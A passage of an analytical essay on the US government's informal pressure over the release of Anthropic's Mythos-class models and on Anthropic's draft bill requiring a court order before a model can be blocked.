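The government took part in Glasswing while fighting Anthropic in court. According to Lin's order, Anthropic briefed senior officials about Mythos before letting anyone outside the company use it. On 17 April Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and news reports around then said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Seven weeks earlier Trump had written of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it". Lin treated these contacts as further evidence that officials did not actually regard the company as a saboteur.

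Officials then began to influence release decisions. The government ordered a limit on Fable 5, a Mythos-class model that Anthropic launched for general use in June 2026. It also got OpenAI to delay a model's release that summer. Trump issued an executive order on pre-release access in June, but developers' participation was still voluntary in early December.

A voluntary arrangement can still be hard to refuse. After February, AI developers knew what had happened to a company that turned down the Pentagon. The Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which Anthropic's brief cites. A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors notices that called certain titles objectionable and mentioned possible prosecution. The distributors stopped selling those books. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even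 without a formal order. An AI developer could make the same argument against an official's request to hold back a model, but it would have to persuade a court that releasing a model is a form of speech. Few developers hoping for government contracts would want to bring such a case.

American officials can see some AI models before release, but unlike Britain's Board of Control, which oversaw the East India Company, they have no general legal power to change what they see. They therefore depend on persuasion and on threats to use whatever other powers they have.

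The bills in Congress would replace some of that bargaining with rules. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic promised to revise that wording after criticism. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

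Anthropic's draft would protect developers from the kind of pressure the company had just experienced, because officials would have to justify a ban to a judge. It would also make a dangerous model harder to stop, because the government would need convincing evidence before anyone had been harmed. For models with downloadable weights, officials would need the court's order before release.
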